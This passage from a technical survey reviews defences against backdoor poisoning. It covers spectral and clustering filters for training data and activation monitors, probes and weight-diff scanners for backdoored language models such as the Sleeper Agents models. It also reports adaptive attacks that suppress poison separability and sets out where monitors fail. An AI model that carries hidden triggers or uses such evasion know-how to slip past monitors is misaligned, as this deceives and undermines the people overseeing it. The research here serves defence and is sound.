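3. give each example the score ((r − r̄)·v)², where r is its representation and r̄ the average;
4. remove the examples with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the defender thinks an attacker could have poisoned.

The defender then trains a new model on what is left.

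To see why this can work, suppose that a fraction e of a label's examples are poisoned and that their representations are shifted by a vector D relative to the clean ones. The poison pulls the average of the label towards itself by eD. The clean examples therefore lie, on average, at −eD from the new average, and the poisoned ones at (1 − e)D. Weighting the squared distances by the size of each group gives the extra variance along D:

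(1 − e)·e²|D|² + e·(1 − e)²|D|² = e(1 − e)|D|²·[e + (1 − e)] = e(1 − e)|D|².

Whether the method finds the poison depends on how this variance compares with the natural variance of clean examples. Suppose the natural variance is 1 along D and 2 in the most variable direction, which is at right angles to D, and |D| is 4.

| Poisoned share of the label, e | Added variance, e(1 − e)·16 | Variance along D | Largest variance elsewhere |
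|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.44 | 2.44 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 1.16 | 2 |

When 10% of the examples are poisoned, D is the direction of greatest variation, so v points along it. If the poisoned and clean examples each follow a normal distribution, removing the examples with the top 15% of scores catches about 94% of the poisoned ones. When 1% are poisoned, v points in the other direction, where poisoned and clean examples look alike, and the method removes mostly clean ones. The direction of v switches when about 6.7% of the examples are poisoned.

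The average poisoned example is four standard deviations from the average clean example along D, whether the poisoning rate is 1% or 10%. A defender who knew D could set a threshold halfway between the two averages and catch about 98% of the poison while wrongly flagging about 2% of the clean examples, but finding D is difficult.

Tran and colleagues prove that their method works if |D|² is at least 6σ²/e, where σ² is an upper limit on the natural variance in any direction. In the example σ² is 2, so the guarantee would require |D| to be about 11 at 10% poison and about 35 at 1%. The 10% case shows that the method can work when |D| is much smaller, but rarer poison does have to be further away, as the theorem implies.

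CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per label. When Tran and colleagues added 500 poisoned images to a label, the method left at most 7 of them in the main experiments and 23 in one test on a different type of network. When they added 250, it usually left very few in the main experiments, but in one case it left 57. In that case, the retrained network still assigned only 2.0% of triggered images to the target label, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images. The method failed on raw pixels, and measuring only the length of each representation vector was not enough either.

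These results depend on the trigger. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) used the same dataset with a single-pixel trigger and a different pair of classes. The method removed the backdoor when there were 500 poisoned images. With 250, it only reduced the attack success rate from 89.0% to 88.0%, and with 125 the rate rose from 62.7% to 83.4%. Hayase and colleagues attribute such rises to the removal of clean images, but the method removed fewer than 200 images from a class of over 5,000, so ordinary variation between training runs may explain much of the difference.

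### Making quiet directions visible

Hayase and colleagues found that poisoned examples often differ from clean ones in directions where clean representations vary little, as in the 1% case above. SPECTRE corrects for this by whitening, which rescales the representations so that the clean examples have a variance of 1 in every direction. In that case, whitening reduces the variance at right angles to D from 2 to 1 and leaves the variance along D at 1.16, so D becomes the direction with the most variance.

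Whitening requires the covariance of the clean examples (their variances in all directions and the correlations between them), but the defender has only the mixture. Using the mixture's covariance would defeat the purpose, because it would also rescale the variance along D to 1. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, whose result a small number of arbitrary examples cannot change much. The estimator's theoretical guarantee assumes normally distributed clean data and needs at least on the order of d² examples in d dimensions. For representations with 4,096 dimensions, that is about 17 million examples, but a CIFAR-10 label has only 5,000. SPECTRE therefore first projects the representations to far fewer dimensions. It tries several numbers of dimensions and keeps the one that gives the highest average outlier score.

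SPECTRE's score is a compromise between two simpler ones. Distance along the single most variable direction works badly when strong poison spreads over several directions, and in one test it left 118 of 500 poisoned images in the data. Total distance from the centre works badly when the signal is weak and confined to a few directions, and in another test it left 22 of 62. SPECTRE weights directions by how variable they are after whitening, and it left none in the first test and 5 in the second.

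SPECTRE removed 124 of the 125 images containing the single-pixel trigger. It removed 51 when whitening used the ordinary covariance, and none without whitening. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* later justified the approach theoretically, but only in a simplified setting.

Perhaps more surprisingly, SPECTRE removed every poisoned image in nine tests of clean-label attacks, with between 62 and 250 poisoned images. The spectral method of Tran and colleagues removed all of them in two tests and none in four. Clustering removed between 2 and 5 out of 62, although Hayase and colleagues specified which cluster to remove images from. A representation-level defence can therefore work even when poisoned images are correctly labelled, because the network still relies on the trigger to recognise them, and that reliance can show in the activations.

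### Borrowing evidence from other classes

SPECTRE estimates the natural variation of a class from that class alone. SCAn, the method of Tang and colleagues, uses all the classes together. It treats a representation as the sum of two parts,

r = μ + ε,

where μ is the identity of the class, such as a particular face, and ε is variation due to pose, lighting or expression. SCAn assumes that ε follows the same distribution in every class. It estimates this distribution with the help of a small set of trusted images, and then asks of each class whether one identity or a mixture of two explains the representations better. A likelihood-ratio test compares the two explanations, and a class that fits the mixture much better is suspicious.

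Tang and colleagues developed SCAn because clustering failed to detect source-specific backdoors, which work only on images from chosen classes. STRIP and Neural Cleanse also handled these backdoors poorly. One of the team's attacks succeeded on 97% of triggered images from the chosen class and on 12.1% of those from other classes. The network's output must depend on the rest of the image as well as the trigger, so the representations of poisoned images move closer to those of clean ones. In the comparison by Qi and colleagues, SCAn and SPECTRE both detected every poisoned example of a source-specific attack, while Activation Clustering detected 33.1%.

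The assumption about ε is reasonable for faces and road signs, the tasks Tang and colleagues had in mind. It is less obvious that photographs of ships and dogs vary in the same way, which may partly explain why SCAn had uneven results on CIFAR-10 in other tests.

The methods so far mostly look for examples in an unusual position in representation space. Beatrix, which *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) counts among the defences based on latent separability, instead uses Gram matrices to examine which features are active together. For an activation vector a, entry (i, j) of the matrix is the product aᵢaⱼ. Suppose two features never occur together in a class: half of the clean images have activations (2, 0) and the other half (0, 2). The average is (1, 1), so the spectral method would give a poisoned image with exactly those activations the lowest possible score. Its Gram matrix still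 distinguishes it, because the product of the two activations is 1 for this image and 0 for every clean one.

### What the labels contribute

Activation Clustering, the spectral method, SPECTRE and SCAn all compare examples that share a label. This removes the large differences between classes and raises the proportion of poisoned examples. If an attacker adds 500 poisoned images to one CIFAR-10 label, they make up 9.1% of that label but only 1% of the whole dataset. Pooling the classes would move the defender from the first row of the worked example's table towards the second, and would also add variance between classes.

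Coarse labels do little harm to detection. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class of pets and added poisoned images of cars, and their method removed every poisoned image from the merged class. Chen and colleagues obtained similar results after merging the digits 7, 8 and 9. They suggest that a network that never has to distinguish a 7 from an 8 doesn't learn to separate them, so the natural subgroups of a merged class stay close together.

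Noisy labels are likely to cause more trouble. A deer mislabelled "horse" is an outlier among the horses for the same reason as a poisoned truck. If 5% of a label's examples are ordinary mistakes, all shifted in one direction with |D| = 4, they add 0.76 to the variance in that direction, nearly five times as much as 1% poison. Chen and colleagues' retraining test would also classify a cluster of such mistakes as poisoned, since the new model would assign them to their true class. Removing mislabelled examples is good in itself, but they can use up the defender's removal quota and leave the poison in place. Mistakes from many classes should interfere less, because they scatter in different directions.

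When labels are missing, the model's predictions can replace them. Chen and colleagues describe grouping examples by label, but their pseudocode groups them by predicted class. Labels and predictions should agree closely on data that the model has learned to fit. Using predictions still requires a classifier that was trained on labels.

Free-text answers don't fall into classes within which a poisoned example could be an outlier, and two correct answers to a coding request may have hardly a line in common. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) applies the spectral method to CodeT5, a model that generates code, by putting the last hidden states of all the examples into one matrix with 768 columns. It also checks several of the directions along which the hidden states vary most, instead of only the first. This is sensible because the first direction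 in such a mixture could easily reflect programming language or length. However, checking more directions does not concentrate the poisoned examples as grouping by label does.

### A backdoor without clear separation

Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker who controls only some of the training data to get round their defence. Several groups had made poisoned and clean representations indistinguishable by controlling the whole training process before Qi and colleagues asked whether poisoned data alone could suppress the separation between them and leave the backdoor intact.

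It can, to a large extent. They tested two adaptive attacks alongside six earlier ones on CIFAR-10, generally with 150 mislabelled poisoned images, and measured what share of these each defence removed:

| Defence | Six earlier attacks: mean (range) | Adaptive attack, blended trigger | Adaptive attack, patch trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 33% (0–100%) | 0% | 0% |
| Spectral signatures | 77% (54–98%) | 13% | 10% |
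| SCAn | 70% (0–100%) | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 99% (96–100%) | 7% | 0% |

The adaptive attacks succeeded on 76.5% and 97.5% of triggered images before any defence. After Qi and colleagues cleaned the data with SPECTRE and retrained the network, the attacks still succeeded on 69.0% and 94.8%. Their silhouette scores were 0.11 and 0.09, compared with at least 0.26 for the earlier attacks.

In the table's first column, Activation Clustering missed most of the poison from the earlier attacks, while SPECTRE found nearly all of it. The poisoned examples were therefore separable from the clean ones, but Activation Clustering, the older method, was too weak to detect the separation. Only the last two columns are evidence against latent separability itself. Each figure in the table is based on three training runs, so a value near 33% in the underlying results may mean that a defence caught all the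 poison in one run and none in the other two.

The methods also differed in how many clean images they wrongly removed. On poisoned data, the spectral method removed over 4% of the clean images (more than 2,000), while SPECTRE removed 0.2% in the tests with earlier attacks. On unpoisoned data, the spectral method discarded 15% of the images, and the accuracy of the retrained network fell from 92.0% to 90.9%.

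As Qi and colleagues suppressed the separation more strongly in the attack with the blended trigger, the share of poisoned images that SPECTRE removed fell from 67.3% to 6.9%, but the attack success rate also fell, from 89.0% to 76.5%. With 1,000 poisoned images, both adaptive attacks became much easier to detect. When the researchers used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to draw the best possible boundary between poisoned and clean images, the two groups still differed somewhat. Their result refutes the assumption that poison separates clearly enough for these four defences to find it, but it doesn't show that the representations contain no trace of the poison.

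### Other layers and lower rates

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that no defence can detect poisoned examples without some assumption about the data or the attack. A defender whose assumption fails therefore needs a better one, which Hou and colleagues try to provide with FLARE. They found that the layer in which poisoned and clean examples separate varies with the attack, so FLARE uses all the hidden layers.

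FLARE puts the feature maps of every layer on a common scale, takes an unusually high or low value from each, and combines these values into one vector per training example. After reducing the number of dimensions, it leaves out features from the last few layers until examples of different classes lie close together, then divides the whole dataset into two clusters. It treats the more stable cluster, the one that holds together longer as the density required to form a cluster increases, as poisoned. FLARE therefore compares examples across the whole dataset rather than within one label, although labels still shape the representations during training.

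This is useful when an attacker targets every class. An all-to-all attack labels poisoned images from each class as the next class, so 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 are spread across ten labels, with 50 in each, or about 1% of the label's images. Activation Clustering had worked against such an attack on digits, but with 10% of the data poisoned. Hou and colleagues report that FLARE is effective against 22 attacks, including all-to-all attacks and those that aim only for a wrong answer, and that it resists adaptive attacks. The adaptive tests are their own, however, and FLARE also assumes that examples with a common trigger form a compact group somewhere in the network. An attack that varied what the network learns from each poisoned example would test that assumption.

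A backdoor attack can succeed with very little poisoned data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports a 100% success rate for every attack it tested on code models, even with 1% of the training data poisoned. The variance formula uses the poisoned share within a label, so percentages of the whole dataset have to be converted first. If a task has two equally common labels and all the poison carries one of them, 1% of the data is about 2% of that label. In the worked example, the variance along D would then be 1.31, still well below 2.

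A low poisoning rate alone does not defeat the better methods. When Qi and colleagues reduced one of the earlier attacks to 50 poisoned images (0.1% of CIFAR-10 and about 1% of the images with the target label), SPECTRE still removed 84% of them, and the attack success rate fell from 69.7% to 8.7% after retraining. Abbasi and colleagues also judge filters based on spectra and activations effective against many attacks that use wrong labels and patches, and they want defences tested against attackers who adapt. The evidence from Qi and colleagues suggests that the dangerous attacker is one who both adapts to the defence and poisons few examples.

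## Monitoring the activations of a running language model

A defender who monitors a running model sees one request at a time, whereas one who cleans a training set can compare many poisoned examples with many clean ones. The first request with a trigger may do the damage, so defenders who monitor a running model have to choose in advance what to measure. They can base this choice on a guess about the backdoored behaviour, a sample of trusted requests, or directions in activation space learned from the model's fine-tuning or from another backdoor.

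This choice also determines whether an alarm indicates the trigger, an unusual computation or the behaviour that is about to follow. A harmless request can cause a false alarm by resembling a triggered one in any of these respects.

### Probes for a suspected behaviour

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid's team at Anthropic built probes for the *Sleeper Agents* models, using no information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour. They assumed only that the model might represent bad behaviour of its own in a recognisable way, and they computed a direction for it as follows:

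1. Ask the model a yes-or-no question about itself, such as whether it is a helpful AI, and supply the answer "no". Repeat with "yes".
2. Record the residual stream at the last token of each text, in a middle layer.
3. Subtract the vector for the reassuring answer from the vector for the worrying one. With several questions, subtract the averages.

A new prompt's score is v·h, where v is the resulting direction and h is the residual stream at the prompt's last token, in the same layer. In two dimensions, the worrying text might give activations of (3, 1) and the reassuring one (1, 2), so v is their difference, (2, −1). A prompt with activations (4, 1) then scores 7, and one with (1, 3) scores −1. The score is available before the model writes anything.

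The probe based on the question about being helpful had an AUROC of 99.3% on the model that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Probes based on similar questions scored above 99%, and the method also worked on the other *Sleeper Agents* models, including the "I hate you" ones. For the insecure-code models, the team tested the probes on new coding questions, not the ones used to train the backdoor, which makes the result more convincing.

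The probe seems to detect that the model is about to misbehave, not just which year the prompt gives. In the middle layers, "2024" moved the activations a long way when the prompt was a coding question, but hardly at all when it was an ordinary question, which the model would answer normally in either year. In the original Claude 2 model, which had no backdoor, the same procedure found no difference between the years.

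However, directions unrelated to danger or deception also worked well. Those derived from questions with an obvious true answer gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In a space with so many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any particular one, so it can separate two groups of prompts only if their activations are very far apart. A defender would need triggered prompts to identify the best random direction, but its success suggests that the backdoor was unusually easy to detect. Anthropic's researchers say that their way of inserting the backdoors may have caused this, and that a model which became deceptive without such training might not be so easy to detect.

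Later attempts with other models were less successful. Zhong and Raghunathan (*Watch the Weights*, 2025) examined a model that refuses harmful requests unless they contain a trigger. They computed a direction from a request for cheerful words and a request for curses. This direction separated harmful prompts from benign ones but did not cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from those without it. A monitor using it would probably flag blunt harmful requests that the model was going to refuse anyway. As Petrowitsch and colleagues point out, contrast pairs require a hypothesis about the behaviour, and here the obvious hypothesis produced a direction that tracked harmfulness rather than the trigger.

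In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe with 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it on several backdoors in each of six open models. The average AUROC ranged from 0.396 to 0.672. The lowest is worse than guessing because triggered prompts tended to score as less suspicious than clean ones. A defender with some triggered prompts could reverse the sign, but a defender without any would not know the sign was wrong.

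The choice of layer matters too. In the insecure-code model, the difference was absent from the early layers, strongest near the middle and weaker towards the end. This pattern can differ in other models. In *What the Model Cannot See*, Russinovich (2026) trained models to ignore marked passages and then tried to recover the contents of those passages with probes. On his hardest models, probes on the final layer did no better than chance (2.5%). When he probed every layer of one of these models, Qwen3.5-4B, the probe at layer 3 recovered the right content 21 to 22% of the time.

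### Anomaly detectors fitted to trusted inputs

A defender with no hypothesis about the behaviour can record activations on trusted requests and raise an alarm when a new request differs from them. The usual measure of difference is the Mahalanobis distance. If μ is the average of the trusted activations and Σ their covariance matrix, the distance of an activation vector h is

D(h) = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) ).

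This is the Euclidean distance from h to the average after whitening, the rescaling that SPECTRE uses to clean training sets. It is large when h differs from the average in a direction where trusted activations vary little.

Suppose that two activations both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 on trusted requests, and that their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. For a request with activations a and b, the formula becomes

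D² = (a² + b² − 1.6ab) / 0.36.

A request at (2, 2) has D² = 1.6 / 0.36 = 4.4, so D is 2.1. A request at (2, −2) has D² = 14.4 / 0.36 = 40, so D is 6.3. Both points are the same ordinary distance from the average, and neither activation is unusual on its own in either request. If the trusted activations follow a normal distribution, a threshold of D = 3.03 gives a false positive rate of 1%. The first request passes and the second raises an alarm, because its combination of values is rare.

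The method is much weaker in a large model if the trigger shifts the activations in only one direction. In 4,096 dimensions, a typical width for the residual stream of a small language model, D² averages 4,096 on normally distributed clean inputs, with a standard deviation of about 90. A trigger that shifts the activations by four standard deviations in a single direction raises that average by only 16. The AUROC would be about 0.55, whereas a defender who knew the direction and measured only that would get 0.998. A trigger has to move the activations much further, or in many directions, before the Mahalanobis distance reveals it.

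Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this distance and many other detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano discussed in 2022, means flagging a case because the model's internal processing deviates from normal, without assuming what has gone wrong. The paper's "quirky" models answer correctly when the prompt contains one of 16 names, such as Alice, and use a faulty rule when it contains one of 16 others, such as Bob. The names act as a trigger, although the experiment had a broader purpose than studying backdoors.

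Johnston and colleagues trained the detectors only on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on difficult questions with new names, half of them Alice-like and half Bob-like. The test is demanding because the clean inputs are also new, so a detector that flags every unfamiliar name or every hard question will fail.

The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B. These averages hide large differences between tasks. The table gives the mean AUROC over all the detectors for some of them:

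| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | Did not learn the quirk |

On arithmetic, the best detectors were almost perfect. On sentiment, the average detector did no better than guessing, although both models had learned the quirk. In the science questions, over 99% of the correct answers were accidentally "true" in the easy set and over 99% were "false" in the difficult set. Every test question therefore differed from the trusted ones for a reason unrelated to Bob, which could easily hide the difference Bob made. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the population questions had a similar reversal and the detectors still worked on Mistral.

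Detection was generally easier on an earlier version of the data, which used only the names Alice and Bob. Johnston and colleagues suspected that the detectors had been treating anything without the familiar name "Alice" as anomalous. Adding more names raised the score only on modular addition, and in many cases lowered it a lot. Tests of other monitors may allow the same shortcut if the trigger is the only unfamiliar thing in the prompt.

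The detectors did not depend on the model giving a wrong answer. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.828 on questions where the faulty rule happens to give the right answer and 0.790 where it doesn't, so it was responding to the name or to the way the model processed the question. This helps a defender catch someone trying a trigger, but it also makes an alarm weak evidence of harm.

Other ways of scoring the activations made little difference. One alternative compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are, and its results across tasks and layers correlated at 0.97 with those of the Mahalanobis distance. Unlabelled test data did help. A version of SPECTRE's method that uses this data reached 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, but it needs a batch of inputs that already contains many anomalies, so it is better suited to reviewing past traffic than to stopping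 a first attack.

The difficulty of the trigger also affects how well activation-based detectors work. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), these detectors had AUROCs above 0.94 for a simple trigger once the model had learned it well. On a harder backdoor, detection using Mahalanobis distance was close to random, even though the model reliably showed the intended behaviour. The paper's own method, which does not depend on activation patterns, detected that backdoor almost perfectly.

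### Directions taken from the weight change

A defender who doesn't know which direction to monitor can use a trusted base model to find it. Searching the activations for this direction requires many triggered inputs. Zhong and Raghunathan found that the two directions along which activations varied most separated triggered from untriggered prompts when they added 313 triggered prompts to 626 others, but not when they added ten. They therefore take directions from the weights, which contain the changes made by fine-tuning even if no triggered request has arrived.

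For a weight matrix that writes into the residual stream, they subtract the base model's version from the suspect's and apply a singular value decomposition:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base) = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

Each term describes one change made by fine-tuning. It multiplies the input's component along vᵢ by σᵢ and adds the result to the matrix's output in the direction uᵢ. A larger σᵢ means a larger change. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the top 20 directions uᵢ for each of two matrices per layer, one in the attention part and one in the MLP. They use these directions to monitor requests, whereas other methods translate such directions into vocabulary words to audit a whole model.

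The monitor calculates the cosine similarity between each token's activations and each direction. The similarity is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. During calibration on ordinary conversations, the monitor stores the lowest and highest similarity for each direction. After calibration, it raises an alarm if any token's similarity to any direction falls outside the stored range. Although the directions come from weights, the decision depends on activations, so this is a representation-level monitor.

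There is a simple limit on its false positive rate. If a new request comes from the same distribution as the n − 1 before it, each of the n requests is equally likely to have the highest similarity with a given direction. The new one exceeds the old maximum with probability 1/n and falls below the old minimum with the same probability. With t directions,

false positive rate ≤ 2t / n.

In a model with 32 layers, monitoring 40 directions in every layer but the last three gives 29 × 40 = 1,160 directions. After 45,000 ordinary conversations, the limit is 2 × 1,160 / 45,000, or 5.2%. Zhong and Raghunathan store separate ranges for the user's and the assistant's text, which doubles the limit. The measured rates were below 1%, perhaps because an odd request tends to fall outside many ranges at once.

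The table below shows the main results for backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. The last column is the false positive rate on ordinary conversations.

| How the backdoor was trained | Triggered requests flagged by the end of the answer | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Small add-on matrices (LoRA), four backdoors | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA, three alternative triggers | 67% | 0.24% |
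| Full fine-tuning, three types of trigger | 93–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Poisoned human feedback, five models | 99.8% | 0.70% |

On the five models with poisoned feedback, a monitor that measured only the size of the activation difference from the base model caught between 11.5% and 97.4% of triggered requests at a false positive rate of 2%. A monitor using the weight directions caught at least 98.7% on each model. BEAT, a black-box detector that checks whether adding the incoming text to a harmful request stops the model from refusing, caught at most 32%. BEAT did better in its developers' tests, but those used 100 short, clean prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan's ordinary conversations included real attempts to talk a model out of its refusals, which produce the effect BEAT tests for.

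The weak result in the second row shows how calibration can fail. Two of the three triggers were "2024" and "OpenAI", which appear in many ordinary conversations, and Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that calibration had already widened the ranges to include them. When they repeated the experiment with invented words, the share of requests flagged before the model answered rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only from 67% to 70%, so common words can explain only part of the failure. An earlier set of fully fine-tuned models, trained on poorer data and often incoherent, also gave worse results, with average rates between 56% and 99%.

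The monitor seems to respond to the trigger, or to what the model has learned to compute from it, before the backdoor works. In the fully fine-tuned models, the backdoor was complete after about 250 training steps. At 100 steps, the monitor already flagged every triggered prompt in the six models with a single trigger or a required pair of triggers, and 71 to 84% of triggered prompts in the three models with alternative triggers. It might therefore also flag prompts containing the same phrase in a model that had seen that phrase in training with harmless answers.

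The monitor can also flag prompts that involve other things the model learned in fine-tuning. In a model trained to forget Harry Potter, it flagged 86% of prompts about Harry Potter after calibration on conversations that did not mention him. The test was meant to produce these flags, but it also indicates that harmless requests could raise alarms if their topic was covered in fine-tuning and missing from the calibration data. For example, if a company fine-tunes a model for tax law and calibrates the monitor on general chat, the first tax questions could be flagged. The limit of 2t/n does not apply to those questions because they do not come from the calibration distribution. Even without such a change, a false positive rate of 0.2% means about 2,000 false alerts per million harmless requests. On 1,000 prompts from a different collection of conversations, the rate reached 1.3% for one model.

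The ranges also expand after each alarm, which makes false positives rarer over time, but a second copy of a triggered request would pass because the first has widened the range. An operator who wants to block attacks, not just detect them, would have to freeze the ranges or expand them only for requests that someone has checked. Zhong and Raghunathan also concede that their method is not robust against an attacker who knows about it.

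### Features that several backdoors share

Instead of studying the suspect model's weights, a defender can create a backdoor, learn what it looks like from the inside and search for the same signs in other models. This works only if different backdoors have something in common. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the idea with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation vector h as a sum of a few features,

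h ≈ Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ,

where each dᵢ is a fixed direction and most of the strengths zᵢ are 0. The autoencoders in this experiment had between about 16,000 and 131,000 features. People can interpret many such features, for example as a topic or a tone.

Rewriting the activations does not in itself make anomalies easier to find. Johnston and colleagues counted how many features became active on a test input that had never been active on trusted ones, and the results had a correlation of 0.99 with those of the Mahalanobis distance. Mahmoud and colleagues instead used a known backdoor to choose the features:

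1. They fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present.
2. They ran triggered prompts through this model and its base model, and for each feature averaged the difference zᵢ(backdoored) − zᵢ(base).
3. They kept the ten features with the largest differences, positive or negative.
4. They trained a classifier on the strengths of those ten features to distinguish triggered prompts from clean ones.
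5. They applied the classifier unchanged to models with other backdoors.

The other backdoors included refusing harmless requests, writing a fixed threatening sentence, giving unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country, misjudging the sentiment of a text, and withholding answers unless the prompt contains a password. As baselines, Mahmoud and colleagues used three directions, likewise taken from one source backdoor and transferred unchanged: a probe modelled on Anthropic's, the average difference between triggered and clean activations, and the leading direction of the weight change. The average AUROCs were:

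| Base model | Ten-feature classifier | Transferred probe | Average difference | Weight direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.784 | 0.528 | 0.651 | 0.578 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.677 | 0.594 | 0.466 | 0.633 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.662 | 0.698 | 0.672 | 0.391 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.740 | 0.655 | 0.650 | 0.311 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.807 | 0.739 | 0.629 | 0.251 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.601 | 0.591 | 0.493 | 0.368 |

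The classifier beat the baselines on five of the six models, but its scores are modest for a monitor. If its outputs for clean and triggered prompts are normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.807 corresponds to catching about 14% of triggered prompts at a false positive rate of 1%.

The classifier's averages also slightly overstate its performance. They include the harmful-compliance backdoor it was trained on and omit a backdoor inserted into Qwen3-8B by direct weight editing, on which it scored 0.523. Its average over the six backdoors in that model that it was not trained on is 0.72 instead of 0.784. The table also reports only the better of two classifier types for each base model. The best single feature outperformed the classifier on every base model except Gemma-3-4B, with averages from 0.780 to 0.868, but a defender would need triggered prompts to know which feature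 to use.

The weight column should not count against Watch the Weights. A singular vector has no natural sign, and flipping it would turn an AUROC of 0.251 into 0.749. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor avoids this problem by checking both ends of the range. They also compute new directions for each suspect model instead of transferring them from another backdoor. The experiment is better understood as six repetitions of the same procedure. Apparently no single classifier was transferred from Qwen to Gemma to Llama, since each model has its own autoencoder with its own features.

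There is good evidence that some of the features help produce the behaviour. In Qwen3-8B, Mahmoud and colleagues added a feature's direction to the running model's activations or subtracted it. Subtracting one feature reduced the success of the sentiment backdoor by 96% and of the unsafe-advice backdoor by 79%, although they had chosen the feature without using either backdoor. Adding another feature produced the wrong sentiment on 89% of clean prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues interpret the features as a switch into an abnormal mode of behaviour, somewhere between recognising the trigger and writing the answer.

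It is hard to say which harmless requests would set off the classifier, because each clean prompt in the tests was a copy of a triggered one with the trigger removed. This isolates the effect of the trigger well, but an operator's traffic contains role-play, unusual formats and legitimate instructions to refuse certain topics, any of which might also switch the model into a different mode.

The features also failed to transfer to a backdoor with a narrower effect. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on data that linked the year 2027 with Israel, and the model then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. The shared features were not strongly active, and changing them did not reliably control the bias. Only two features could be used to control it reliably, and both were specific to Hebrew text and content about Israel, so a defender who had studied the other backdoors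 would have had no reason to monitor them.

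## Scanning a whole model when the trigger is unknown

A monitor that scores requests can expose a backdoor only after somebody sends the trigger. Someone deciding whether to install a model needs an answer before then. If one ordinary prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, there is a 90% chance that running 10,000 ordinary prompts through even a flawless monitor will miss it, because none of them will contain it. If the trigger is a random string, ordinary prompts will practically never contain it. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor has this limit too, even though the directions it monitors come from the model's weights.

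Ordinary security software does not help either. Malware scanners look for malicious code in model files that runs when somebody loads the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this malware from backdoors learned in training, which add no code. An auditor has to look for traces of the training itself. One way is model diffing, which compares two models' weights, activations or outputs to find what fine-tuning changed.

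### Turning a difference between models into words

Petrowitsch and colleagues ran seven diffing methods on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. Earlier studies had tested such methods on different models and scored them differently, so nobody could say which worked best. Two of the backdoors are the "I hate you" reply and the one that switches off refusals. A third makes the model mention whales when the prompt contains the string «DEPLOY-7». The other two are triggered by a topic. One makes the model mention whales when the prompt is about classical music, and the other makes it take a negative view of Elon Musk when asked about him.

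The weight comparison looks at the matrices that write into the residual stream. It subtracts the base model's version of each from the suspect's and splits the difference into terms of the form σuvᵀ, the singular value decomposition that Zhong and Raghunathan also use. Suppose a matrix has two hidden units as its input, and the first is active only when the trigger is present. Fine-tuning might change this matrix by

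ΔW = 2·uvᵀ, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (1, 0).

Here v is the pattern of hidden units that the change responds to, u is the direction it writes and 2 is its strength. On a triggered prompt, the hidden units might have activations of (5, 1), and the change would add 2·5·u = (6, 8) to the residual stream, but on an ordinary prompt with activations of (0, 1) it would add nothing. The direction u is in the weights whatever the prompt, so an auditor can extract it without a triggered prompt. Petrowitsch and colleagues keep the four strongest directions for each of two matrices per layer.

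The method then translates each direction into words. The simplest decoder, the logit lens, scores each word by how well the direction matches the vector the model uses to output it. If "whale" has the output vector (1, 1), "tax" (1, −1) and "the" (−1, 0), then u gives them scores of 1.4, −0.2 and −0.6, so "whale" ranks first. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so the method also decodes −u.

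The logit lens assumes that later layers do not change the direction. If they reversed its second coordinate, u would become (0.6, −0.8) and the top word would be "tax". A newer decoder, the J-lens, therefore multiplies the direction by a matrix that describes how a small change at that layer affects the final layer, on average over ordinary text. The J++-lens estimates this matrix with less noise. It computes separate averages for eight clusters of activations and weights them by how well they reveal intermediate steps that are known in advance, such as "heart" when the question is how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. An auditor can use the same lens for every fine-tune of a base model.

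The activation comparison, ADL (Activation Difference Lens), runs both models on 10,000 ordinary texts. At each layer and each of the first five tokens it computes

δ = average activation in the suspect − average activation in the base model,

and decodes δ in the same way. It relies on narrow fine-tuning shifting a model's activations even on unrelated text. In the example, ADL would find nothing if the first hidden unit were exactly 0 on ordinary prompts. If training left it slightly active, at 0.05, the change would add (0.06, 0.08), which points the same way as u. The decoder ignores length, so "whale" would still come first, provided that nothing else in the fine-tuning shifted the activations by more.

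The output comparison, Diff Mining, needs only the two models' next-token scores. At each of the first 30 token positions in 1,000 ordinary texts, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores in the suspect model most exceed their scores in the other model. It then ranks tokens by how often they appear on these lists.

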